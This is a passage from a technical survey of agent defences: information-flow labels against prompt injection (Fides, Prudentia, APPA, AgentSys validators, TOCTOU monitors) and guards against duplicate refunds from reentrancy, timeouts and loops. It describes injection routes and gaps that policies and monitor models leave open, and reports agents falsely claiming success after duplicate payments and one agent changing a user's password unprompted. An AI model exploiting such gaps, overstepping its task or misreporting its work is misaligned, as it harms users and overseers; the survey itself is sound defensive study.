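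On AgentDojo, CXI executed 204 actions under its full checks, again without a violation. The agents safely completed 199 of 720 episodes across six test conditions, so this total isn't a completion rate for CXI.

As with Portico's contracts, the same policies define what CXI blocks and what counts as a violation. Writing them takes a lot of work. The audited set covered 24 tools with 149 fields, and the first review found 18 problems, nine of them severe, such as approvals in natural language and missing limits on where a value could go. Santos-Grueiro fixed these before the final audit and warns that policies written by other people would still need review.

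### Microsoft's experimental versions

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Fides was available as an experimental feature in Agent Framework, the company's library for building agents. The developer labels the data sources and declares what each tool accepts, and the framework carries the labels from call to call. By default, it hides untrusted results from the main model.

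Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental label tracking in Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, and on optional labels in GitHub's MCP server. The server marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read a stranger's public issue and then a private file has an untrusted, private context, and the policy stops it from posting in public. This would block the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated. An agent that works only with public or only with private repositories can finish without interruption. According to Microsoft, Copilot CLI doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or support labels for other MCP servers.

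Kravchenko and colleagues tested two configurations of the Agent Framework version on three 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, with prompts that encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions, attacks succeeded in 5% to 31% of episodes. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office workflows, attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. Kravchenko and colleagues' own system, APPA, had no successful attacks in 1,320 episodes on the two benchmarks.

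The attacks used paths that the policies left open, so these figures don't contradict Costa and colleagues' proof. In one configuration, nothing checked text that went from the agent's memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded. On Bench-Corp, the policies did not specify the exact recipients or the order of approvals that the tasks required. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote these policies themselves and say the comparison applies only to these configurations. But a company adopting Fides would also have to write its own policies and could leave similar gaps.

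### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The agent can't choose its actions without reading the list, because a yes-or-no answer about the list wouldn't contain enough information. Once the agent reads it, its context becomes untrusted, and Fides refuses the consequential steps or asks the user to approve them.

APPA lets the agent read such text in a temporary copy of the conversation, which can return only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The original conversation keeps its label if the policy accepts these values as trusted. When the researchers removed this feature, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 56.5% of Bench-Corp tasks instead of 88%. The method suits tasks where the agent sorts text or extracts facts from it. It doesn't help with an open-ended list of instructions, and planted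 text can still cause the copy to return a false value that fits the format.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who include several of Fides's designers, respond in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* to the wider complaint that taint tracking lowers utility. They argue that earlier tests compared a protected agent that had to finish without any approvals with an unprotected agent that never needed one. Many products already ask the user before every consequential action. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, runs read-only tools automatically and asks before running others. A fairer test for such a product would measure how many approval requests the labels make unnecessary.

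With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that always asked for approval needed about 48 approvals in total for the tasks it completed. Label checks reduced this to 32 and Fides to 19, with about the same completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of Fides whose model is given the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It completed 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for Fides and 24% for the agent that always asked. Needing fewer approvals is useful in products that already ask for them, but less useful for agents that people leave to work unattended, because an agent that stops for approval gets nothing done until somebody returns.

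Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data. If an emailed to-do list has ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But endorsement makes the whole email trusted, so if the user overlooks a planted eleventh item, the policy won't flag the resulting action. Separate approvals would at least have shown that action to the user.

Hidden variables work very well when a task doesn't depend on untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. The same attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Users asked the agent only to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never needed to read what strangers had written.

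### Influence that no label captures

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that tracking the paths between tools misses some of the influence in agents. In one example, a poisoned search result leads an agent to call a different tool from the usual one, but the trace contains no direct evidence that the search result caused the change. Their program, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence in the log after a run by asking a language model whether the call would still have happened if the search result had been neutral.

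On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and Fides 0.522 on F1, which combines the share of real flows a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. However, the test used Fides as a detector that searched finished logs for known paths between tools. As a planner, Fides would have either hidden the search result or marked the context as untrusted once the model had read it. It could then have refused the call without tracing why the model made it. The result is therefore better evidence about investigating incidents than about preventing them.

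A harder case is an attack that works through the user. Suppose planted text distorts the quarantined model's summary of an email, and the user believes the summary and asks the agent to make a payment. The request is trusted because the user typed it. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges a similar limit in CXI, where quoted text may influence people or systems that CXI doesn't control.

### Wrong labels and lost labels

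Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but an agent with many unlabelled tools would soon be unable to do much. APPA treats data from unlabelled tools as unknown, lets the agent continue, and blocks a sensitive call that depends on that data unless trusted code can determine the label.

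Even a deliberate label can be wrong. GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, but an employee may have pasted a customer's message into a private issue. In the AgentDojo tests, Fides treated the amounts of bank transactions as trusted because no attack in the benchmark used them. In one task, the agent saw an unusually large amount, judged the transaction suspicious and changed the user's password. Costa and colleagues note that this broke no policy, but whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger a password change.

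A correct label can also come too late to prevent a leak. Bench-Corp includes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Software that checks only the context's label before the call finds nothing confidential, and the email has already been sent by the time the result comes back. APPA combines the context's label with the label it expects the result to have, and checks the combined label before the tool runs.

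If an agent saves a note from a web page and retrieves it days later, the note may come back without its labels, leaving no record of its origin. Cai and colleagues store the labels with the note and restore them together. Labels also need to accompany data that passes between services. Microsoft's prototypes put them in the metadata of MCP calls and results, and a separate gateway can add labels for servers that don't supply them. MCP doesn't yet define such labels, though Microsoft plans to propose them. Software that ignores the metadata will drop the labels.

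Labels also don't protect against a malicious tool, because Fides and Prudentia both trust tools and their descriptions. The ticker helper in Li and colleagues' study, for example, could return the wrong company's ticker with the label "trusted".

### Approvals granted by habit

When a policy check fails, the software can ask the user to approve the action, but users who see many requests may stop reading them. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue. They argue that labels help because they reduce the number of requests and because an attacker can't persuade the software to skip one. An attacker might still influence what a request shows. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying where the data came from, but leave the design of such screens to future work. Agent Framework currently shows which tool it blocked and which label caused the block. Microsoft calls these approvals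 coarse and has asked for ideas on how to explain them better.

No users took part in the Prudentia experiments. The researchers counted each failed check in a completed task as one approval and assumed that a person would recognise and refuse any harmful call. On that assumption, an agent that asks 48 times is as safe as one that asks 19 times. People probably read 19 requests more carefully than 48, but the experiments did not measure this.

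## Checks on nested, repeated and interrupted calls

Labels and permissions don't show whether the same refund is already in progress, so the checks in Fides or AgentCap could allow both payments from the refund tool that asks the model for a confirmation note before marking the order as refunded. Smart contract researchers have defined the property this tool lacks, but agent developers so far have only partial substitutes for a proof that a tool has it.

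### What a reentrancy proof establishes

Grossman and colleagues (2018), in *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts*, call a contract *effectively callback-free* if every run with nested calls into it has the same effect as some run without them. Callbacks can still happen, but they can't lead to a result that would be impossible if each call finished before the next began.

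The contract that holds 100 and owes one depositor 10 pays out 50 over five nested withdrawals. Five separate withdrawals would pay only 10, because the first sets the record to zero and the other four then pay nothing. The contract is therefore not effectively callback-free. The version that updates the record before paying is effectively callback-free, because a nested run ends as if the depositor had withdrawn once and tried again afterwards.

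Grossman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified version of The DAO's code, in which everybody's credits should add up to the contract's balance:

$$\sum_{o} credit[o] = balance$$

In the example, the depositor starts with 10 in credits, everyone else has a total of 90, and the contract's balance is 100. Just after the first payment, the credits still total 100 but the balance is 90. The nested call starts during the brief interval when the equation is false. When the attack ends, the credits total 90 but the contract holds only 50.

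A programmer who knows that a contract is effectively callback-free can ignore nested calls when checking this equation, and only needs to show that each call, running alone, makes the equation true again by the time it finishes. A monitor can test the property on a single run, but only a proof about the code covers every run. The property is also unrelated to authority, so a contract that lets strangers withdraw other people's money through ordinary, separate calls is still effectively callback-free.

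### What the same proof would need for an agent

There seems to be no published proof of this kind for language model agents. LACUNA and AgentSys handle nested calls but are designed for other properties.

A checker that compares a nested run with one without nesting has to know which records each tool reads and changes. Ethereum manages the storage that holds a contract's records. An agent's refund tool, however, may keep one record in a shop's database and another at a payment company, and its description may mention neither. The tool's developer would have to declare these records.

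The checker also has to track which calls are still open. Ethereum can do this because it runs every nested call itself, but an MCP host can't detect the model calls that a server makes through its own provider.

Finally, the checker has to determine what each call did. Ethereum undoes a failed transaction's changes, but a payment request that times out may still have moved money.

A proof about the refund tool could account for the model's unpredictability by assuming that the model may request any tool with any arguments. Proofs about contracts are similar, because the author of a contract can't predict what a stranger's contract will do when it receives a payment, so the proof has to hold whatever the stranger's code does. Proving this kind of result seems feasible for one tool that keeps all its records in one database, but it would be much harder for an agent whose tools come from five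 companies.

### Call graphs and reentrancy labels

Tian Pan's April 2026 essay *Tool Reentrancy Is the Bug Class Your Function-Calling Layer Doesn't Know Exists* proposes ways to supply some of the missing information. Pan, an engineer, provides no measurements and writes that none of the machinery exists yet for tools.

Pan describes an agent that received a simple question and crashed after 25 tool calls. One tool had called the model, which chose a second tool. The second tool called the model to format its output, and the model chose the first tool again. The developer's trace viewer showed the nested calls as a flat list, so the agent seemed to be picking tools at random.

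In Pan's design, the software that runs the tools keeps a graph of which call started which. Before running a tool, it checks the unfinished calls that led to the request. If it finds the same tool with the same arguments, it can refuse and tell the model why, so the model can try something else. Developers would also label each tool as safe or unsafe to call again before it finishes, with "unsafe" as the default. Pan wants separate limits on nesting depth and turns, since a task might reasonably need thirty turns but only three levels of nesting.

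The graph would catch the second refund if the model requested it with identical arguments. If the model gave a different reason for the refund, the arguments would no longer match, but the label on the tool would still catch the request. The label wouldn't cover another tool that uses the same records, such as one that issues store credit for returned orders. A lock on a single function of a contract has the same gap. Closing the gap between the tools would mean labelling the shared records as well as the refund tool.

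Both checks also work only while the first call is open. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a server ends the call when it needs the model's help, so the first refund call would already be closed when the model requested the refund again.

Pan acknowledges that an agent can also loop while using different tools and arguments each time, and that detecting this would require a more sophisticated method. He expects the simple comparison to catch most cases in practice but gives no data to support this.

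### Finding loops that have no effective limit

A loop can be expensive even if it never damages a record. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, published in July 2026, presents a program called IAL-Scan that searches an agent's source code for such loops before anyone runs it:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, growing data and limits. It supports eight frameworks. In some of them, a loop appears only in how the developer has connected the parts, not as a loop in the code.
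2. It joins these parts into a graph and looks for cycles that repeat something costly or keep adding to stored data, such as the message history.
3. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner agent's turns doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count either, because the model may never produce the required output.
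4. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, discards candidates that seem harmless or have a firm limit after all.

An assistant published by NVIDIA contained a retry loop with no limit. If the model returned an empty reply, the code added a message asking for a real one and called the model again.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. It reported 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The reviewers judged from reading the code that the confirmed loops could run without limit, but did not observe them doing so.

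Most of that precision comes from the language model in the last step. Without it, 272 of the 340 candidates IAL-Scan reported were false alarms. Its results also varied: two repeat runs on the same candidates kept 64 and 60 of the 68 real loops, and GPT-5.4 mini kept only 41. The researchers also checked the additional reports of two simpler methods and found seven real loops that IAL-Scan had missed, so the 47 affected projects, under 1% of the total, are a minimum.

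The researchers expected 65 of the 68 loops to run up costs or tie up a model. They mention that a loop can also repeat actions in the outside world, but their breakdown of impacts has no category for this. A payment that is made twice and then stops would not count as an infinite loop.

### Why a step limit allows a second refund

The simplest protection against endless loops is a limit on steps. LangGraph stops an agent after 25 steps by default, according to Pan. If each step costs at most $c$, a limit of $n$ steps caps the total cost at $nc$. The limit works well for controlling computing costs, since 25 model calls are usually affordable.

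The step limit offers much less protection against repeated $200 refunds. A second payment needs only one more tool call, and 25 steps could in principle pay out $5,000. Lowering the limit doesn't prevent a duplicate refund, because any limit that lets the agent do useful work leaves room for two payments. The shop needs to allow only one refund per order, which requires a record of which orders have been refunded.

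A depth limit can also cause a problem by stopping an agent halfway through an action. In LACUNA, a nested model request that exceeds the depth cap fails with an error. Suppose the agent's code pays a refund, asks the model for a note, and then marks the order as refunded. If the request exceeds the cap and the code doesn't handle the error, the code stops after paying but before marking the order. A later attempt would find the order unmarked and pay again.

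LACUNA's compiler check has a similar limit. Rejected code never runs, but the compiler checks the code for a nested request only when the program reaches that request, and by then the outer code may already have made a payment. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the code, the compiler rejected 8.6% of it for research questions and 22.4% for retail customer service. Most rejections probably do no harm, because LACUNA sends the error back to the model to try again, and the request fails only if the model uses up its attempts.

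### Conditions before and after each call

Some systems check the circumstances of a call instead of counting calls. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool $t$ a precondition $P_t$, which must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition $Q_t$, which its result must satisfy. ToolGate keeps a record $S$ of facts that it trusts. After step $k$, when the tool has returned a result $r_t$, it updates the record as follows:

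$$S_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \text{Update}_t(S_k, r_t) & \text{if } (S_k, r_t) \text{ satisfies } Q_t \\ S_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the refund tool, the precondition could be that $S$ doesn't list the order as refunded. ToolGate would add the order to $S$ after a successful refund, so a later request for the same refund would fail. This would stop a model from repeating a completed refund by mistake.

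ToolGate wouldn't stop a nested refund, because it updates $S$ only after the tool has finished and its result has passed the check. Until then, $S$ shows the order as not refunded. The contract that paid before updating its record had the same flaw. A timeout creates a similar problem. ToolGate has no result to check, so $S$ stays the same even if the customer has received the money.

In tests on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of realistic tools, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of requested calls, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% afterwards. The later rejections keep bad results away from the model, but they can't undo a payment or an email the tool has already sent.

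Using both checks raised the average share of MCP-Universe tasks that agents completed with GPT-5.2 from 37.6% to 57.0%. Liu and colleagues did not measure duplicate actions, so this result provides little evidence about them. They note that their test environment was largely static and may not reflect network delays or changing data.

### AgentSys and its validator

AgentSys, from February 2026, has a check specifically for nested calls, although the check is meant to stop planted instructions. Before the main agent calls a tool, it lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address. A separate worker agent then reads the tool's raw output and returns only a small structured object. The worker can call other tools, and each call gets its own worker.

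In AgentSys, if a worker requests a tool that could change something, such as one that sends email, a validator model compares the request with the user's task and the earlier calls. If the validator refuses, another model deletes any text in the tool's output that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. AgentSys limits the number of restarts.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to 0.78%. Attacks that another model refined to defeat AgentSys succeeded 2.06% of the time. On the ASB benchmark, the attack success rate with AgentSys was 4.25%. When there was no attack, agents completed about as many tasks with AgentSys as without it (64.36% compared with 63.54%), but used about four times as many tokens.

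Most of the protection came from keeping raw output away from the main agent. With workers but no validator or cleaning step, attacks succeeded in 2.19% of cases, though the agents completed only 56.10% of their tasks. Isolation helps partly because planted text otherwise stays in the model's input for the rest of the task. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 60.53% of the time when the planted text arrived in the first result and 15.38% when it arrived in the second.

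The validator is a language model, so it can approve a harmful call or refuse a useful one. It never sees the raw tool output, which removes an attacker's most direct way to influence it. But it does see the arguments of the proposed call, which the worker chose after reading that output. The validator checks only the workers' calls, so the main agent's own calls go ahead without its approval, even though a text field in a worker's answer can carry an attacker's text to the main agent.

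The validator receives the list of earlier calls, so it might detect a second refund, but it might also approve it as part of the task because the user asked for a refund. The AgentDojo and ASB results don't show how often the validator would detect a duplicate, because both benchmarks test planted instructions.

### Records that change between calls

An agent can act on outdated information even when its calls don't overlap. Suppose it reads a file of payment details, confirms that they are correct, and then tells another tool to make the payment using that file. If someone replaces the file after the check, the tool makes the wrong payment. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. Agents may be especially prone to it because the model takes time to read one result and choose the next call.

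Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo's ordinary user tasks. They kept the 66 tasks with at least two tool calls and labelled 56 as potentially vulnerable because a later call relies on something an earlier call read. This definition is broad, since it includes tasks nobody would have a reason to interfere with.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences. In the first, a model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something early and use it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. They suggest that the original requests were too specific to leave much room for a different plan.

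Another defence monitors the sequence of calls. GPT-4o lists risky pairs of calls in advance from the tool descriptions, and the software halts the agent before it completes one. The monitor recognised 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans. It missed so many because its list is based only on the tool descriptions, while the researchers also considered the user's request when labelling sequences as vulnerable.

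The remaining defence fuses a risky pair into one tool that performs both operations. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, which leaves an attacker much less time to interfere. However, the model can't read the first result before the second operation starts, so fusing doesn't suit tasks that need the model's judgement in between. A service can close the gap completely with a conditional write, which changes a record only if it hasn't changed since the agent read it.

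With all three defences, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the starting figure is only 12% when they had found 55 vulnerable plans among 66 tasks. The 12% may count only the sequences that the monitor recognised, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable plans.

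The change can also happen within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies cases where a web page changes after a browser agent chooses what to click but before the click takes effect. Fusing two tools would not help in these cases, because there is only one action.

### A refund that times out

When an agent requests a refund and receives a timeout error, the payment service may never have received the request, or it may have issued the refund and then failed to deliver its reply. Retrying may therefore refund the customer twice, while giving up may leave the customer without a refund.

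*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) tested software that, after an unclear failure, checks whether the action has taken effect. The software retries only if the action seems to be missing, and sends an idempotency key so that the service can recognise the repeat. The study used a simulator, one model (Gemini Flash-Lite) and two tasks. One task included sending a new customer exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice.

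At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. The comparison is biased towards the new software because the other agent's prompt included instructions to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. Each setting had just 25 runs, and only four of the six comparisons have p-values below 0.05, although Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction as significant in every setting.

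The remaining duplicates are not surprising, because checking first can't always work. Jiapeng Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by comparing two situations. In one, the request never arrived and never will. In the other, it is still on its way and will take effect after a delay $\delta$. A completed action takes time $\lambda$ to show up in the service's records. In both, the agent sees a timeout and then finds no refund on record.

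An agent that always completes the task in the first situation within some time $T$ has to send the request again before $T$. If

$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then everything it has seen by that point is the same in the second situation, so it sends the request again there too. The original request then arrives as well, and the customer receives two payments. The agent can avoid this if it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long before checking. It can also ask a person who is able to find out what happened.

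### How often agents repeat an action

Li also tested nine recent models in 25,930 simulated runs, most of which included a deliberate fault. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs. The agent sees no error in that case, so it has no reason to check.

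The table shows how often four of the models produced a duplicate. In the ordinary version of the test, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted idempotency keys. In the other version, every action that needed a key accepted one.

| Fault | Few services accept keys | Keys available wherever needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action succeeds but the reply is lost | 9% | 4% |
| Action succeeds but the server reports an error | 21% | 6% |
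| Action takes effect after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Batch of actions stops halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When the models could attach keys, they did so in 98% of runs, without special software to make them do it. These percentages apply only to runs in which a fault occurred, so they don't measure how often real services fail in these ways.

Waiting was a poor substitute for keys when delays varied widely. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking finished the task without duplicates in 84% of runs, averaging 50 simulated minutes per run. Software that attached keys automatically did so in 94% of runs, averaging 1.5 simulated minutes.

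A lookup that misses recent actions can be worse than no lookup. Agents duplicated 31% of the actions that appeared in the records only after a delay, compared with 13% of those they could not look up at all. When they had no lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in the simulation. Users can't rely on an agent to report its own mistakes. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task.

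An agent that never retries after a timeout would make no duplicate payments but leave some customers unpaid, so a low duplicate rate alone doesn't show that an agent handles timeouts well. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore records what an agent decides after a timeout and replays the decision in every hidden situation that fits what the agent saw. A retry that happened to work once doesn't count as justified if it could have paid somebody twice.

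### What makes an idempotency key work

Li also proves that resending a request with the same key until a reply arrives is safe if the service acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. For batches, the service must also resume where it stopped. The experiments produced no duplicates in the 432 cases where the agent resent a delayed request with its original key. The duplicates came from 56 cases in which the first request had no key and two in which the agent made up a new key for the retry. Li suggests that the software around the model should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

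The service also has to use the key correctly. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) simulated a service that checks whether a key is new when a request arrives but doesn't reserve it. The original request passes the check and is then delayed. The retry arrives with the same key, also passes, and takes effect. The original then takes effect too, because the service doesn't check again. In this simulation, retries with a key produced as many duplicates as retries without one. The service leaves a gap between checking and recording, like the contract that paid before updating its record. ScopeGate's rule that every payment must carry a key doesn't protect against this flaw.

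A key can also prevent the nested refund if the tool's developer chooses it carefully. If the model requests the refund again while the first call is still open, software that creates a new key for each request would let the second request through. If the key is the order number, both requests would have the same key, so a service that reserved it on arrival would pay only once.

That key would also block a legitimate second refund when a customer returns two items from one order on different days, so it would have to identify the item too. Mansoor and colleagues' software has a similar problem because it builds each key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time period. Two genuine payments with the same details in the same period would get the same key, and the service would make only one of them. For messages, tickets and new charges, the developer has to decide which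 requests count as the same one. Some services remove the need to decide this for refunds, such as Li's simulated billing service, where refunding the same charge a second time has no effect.
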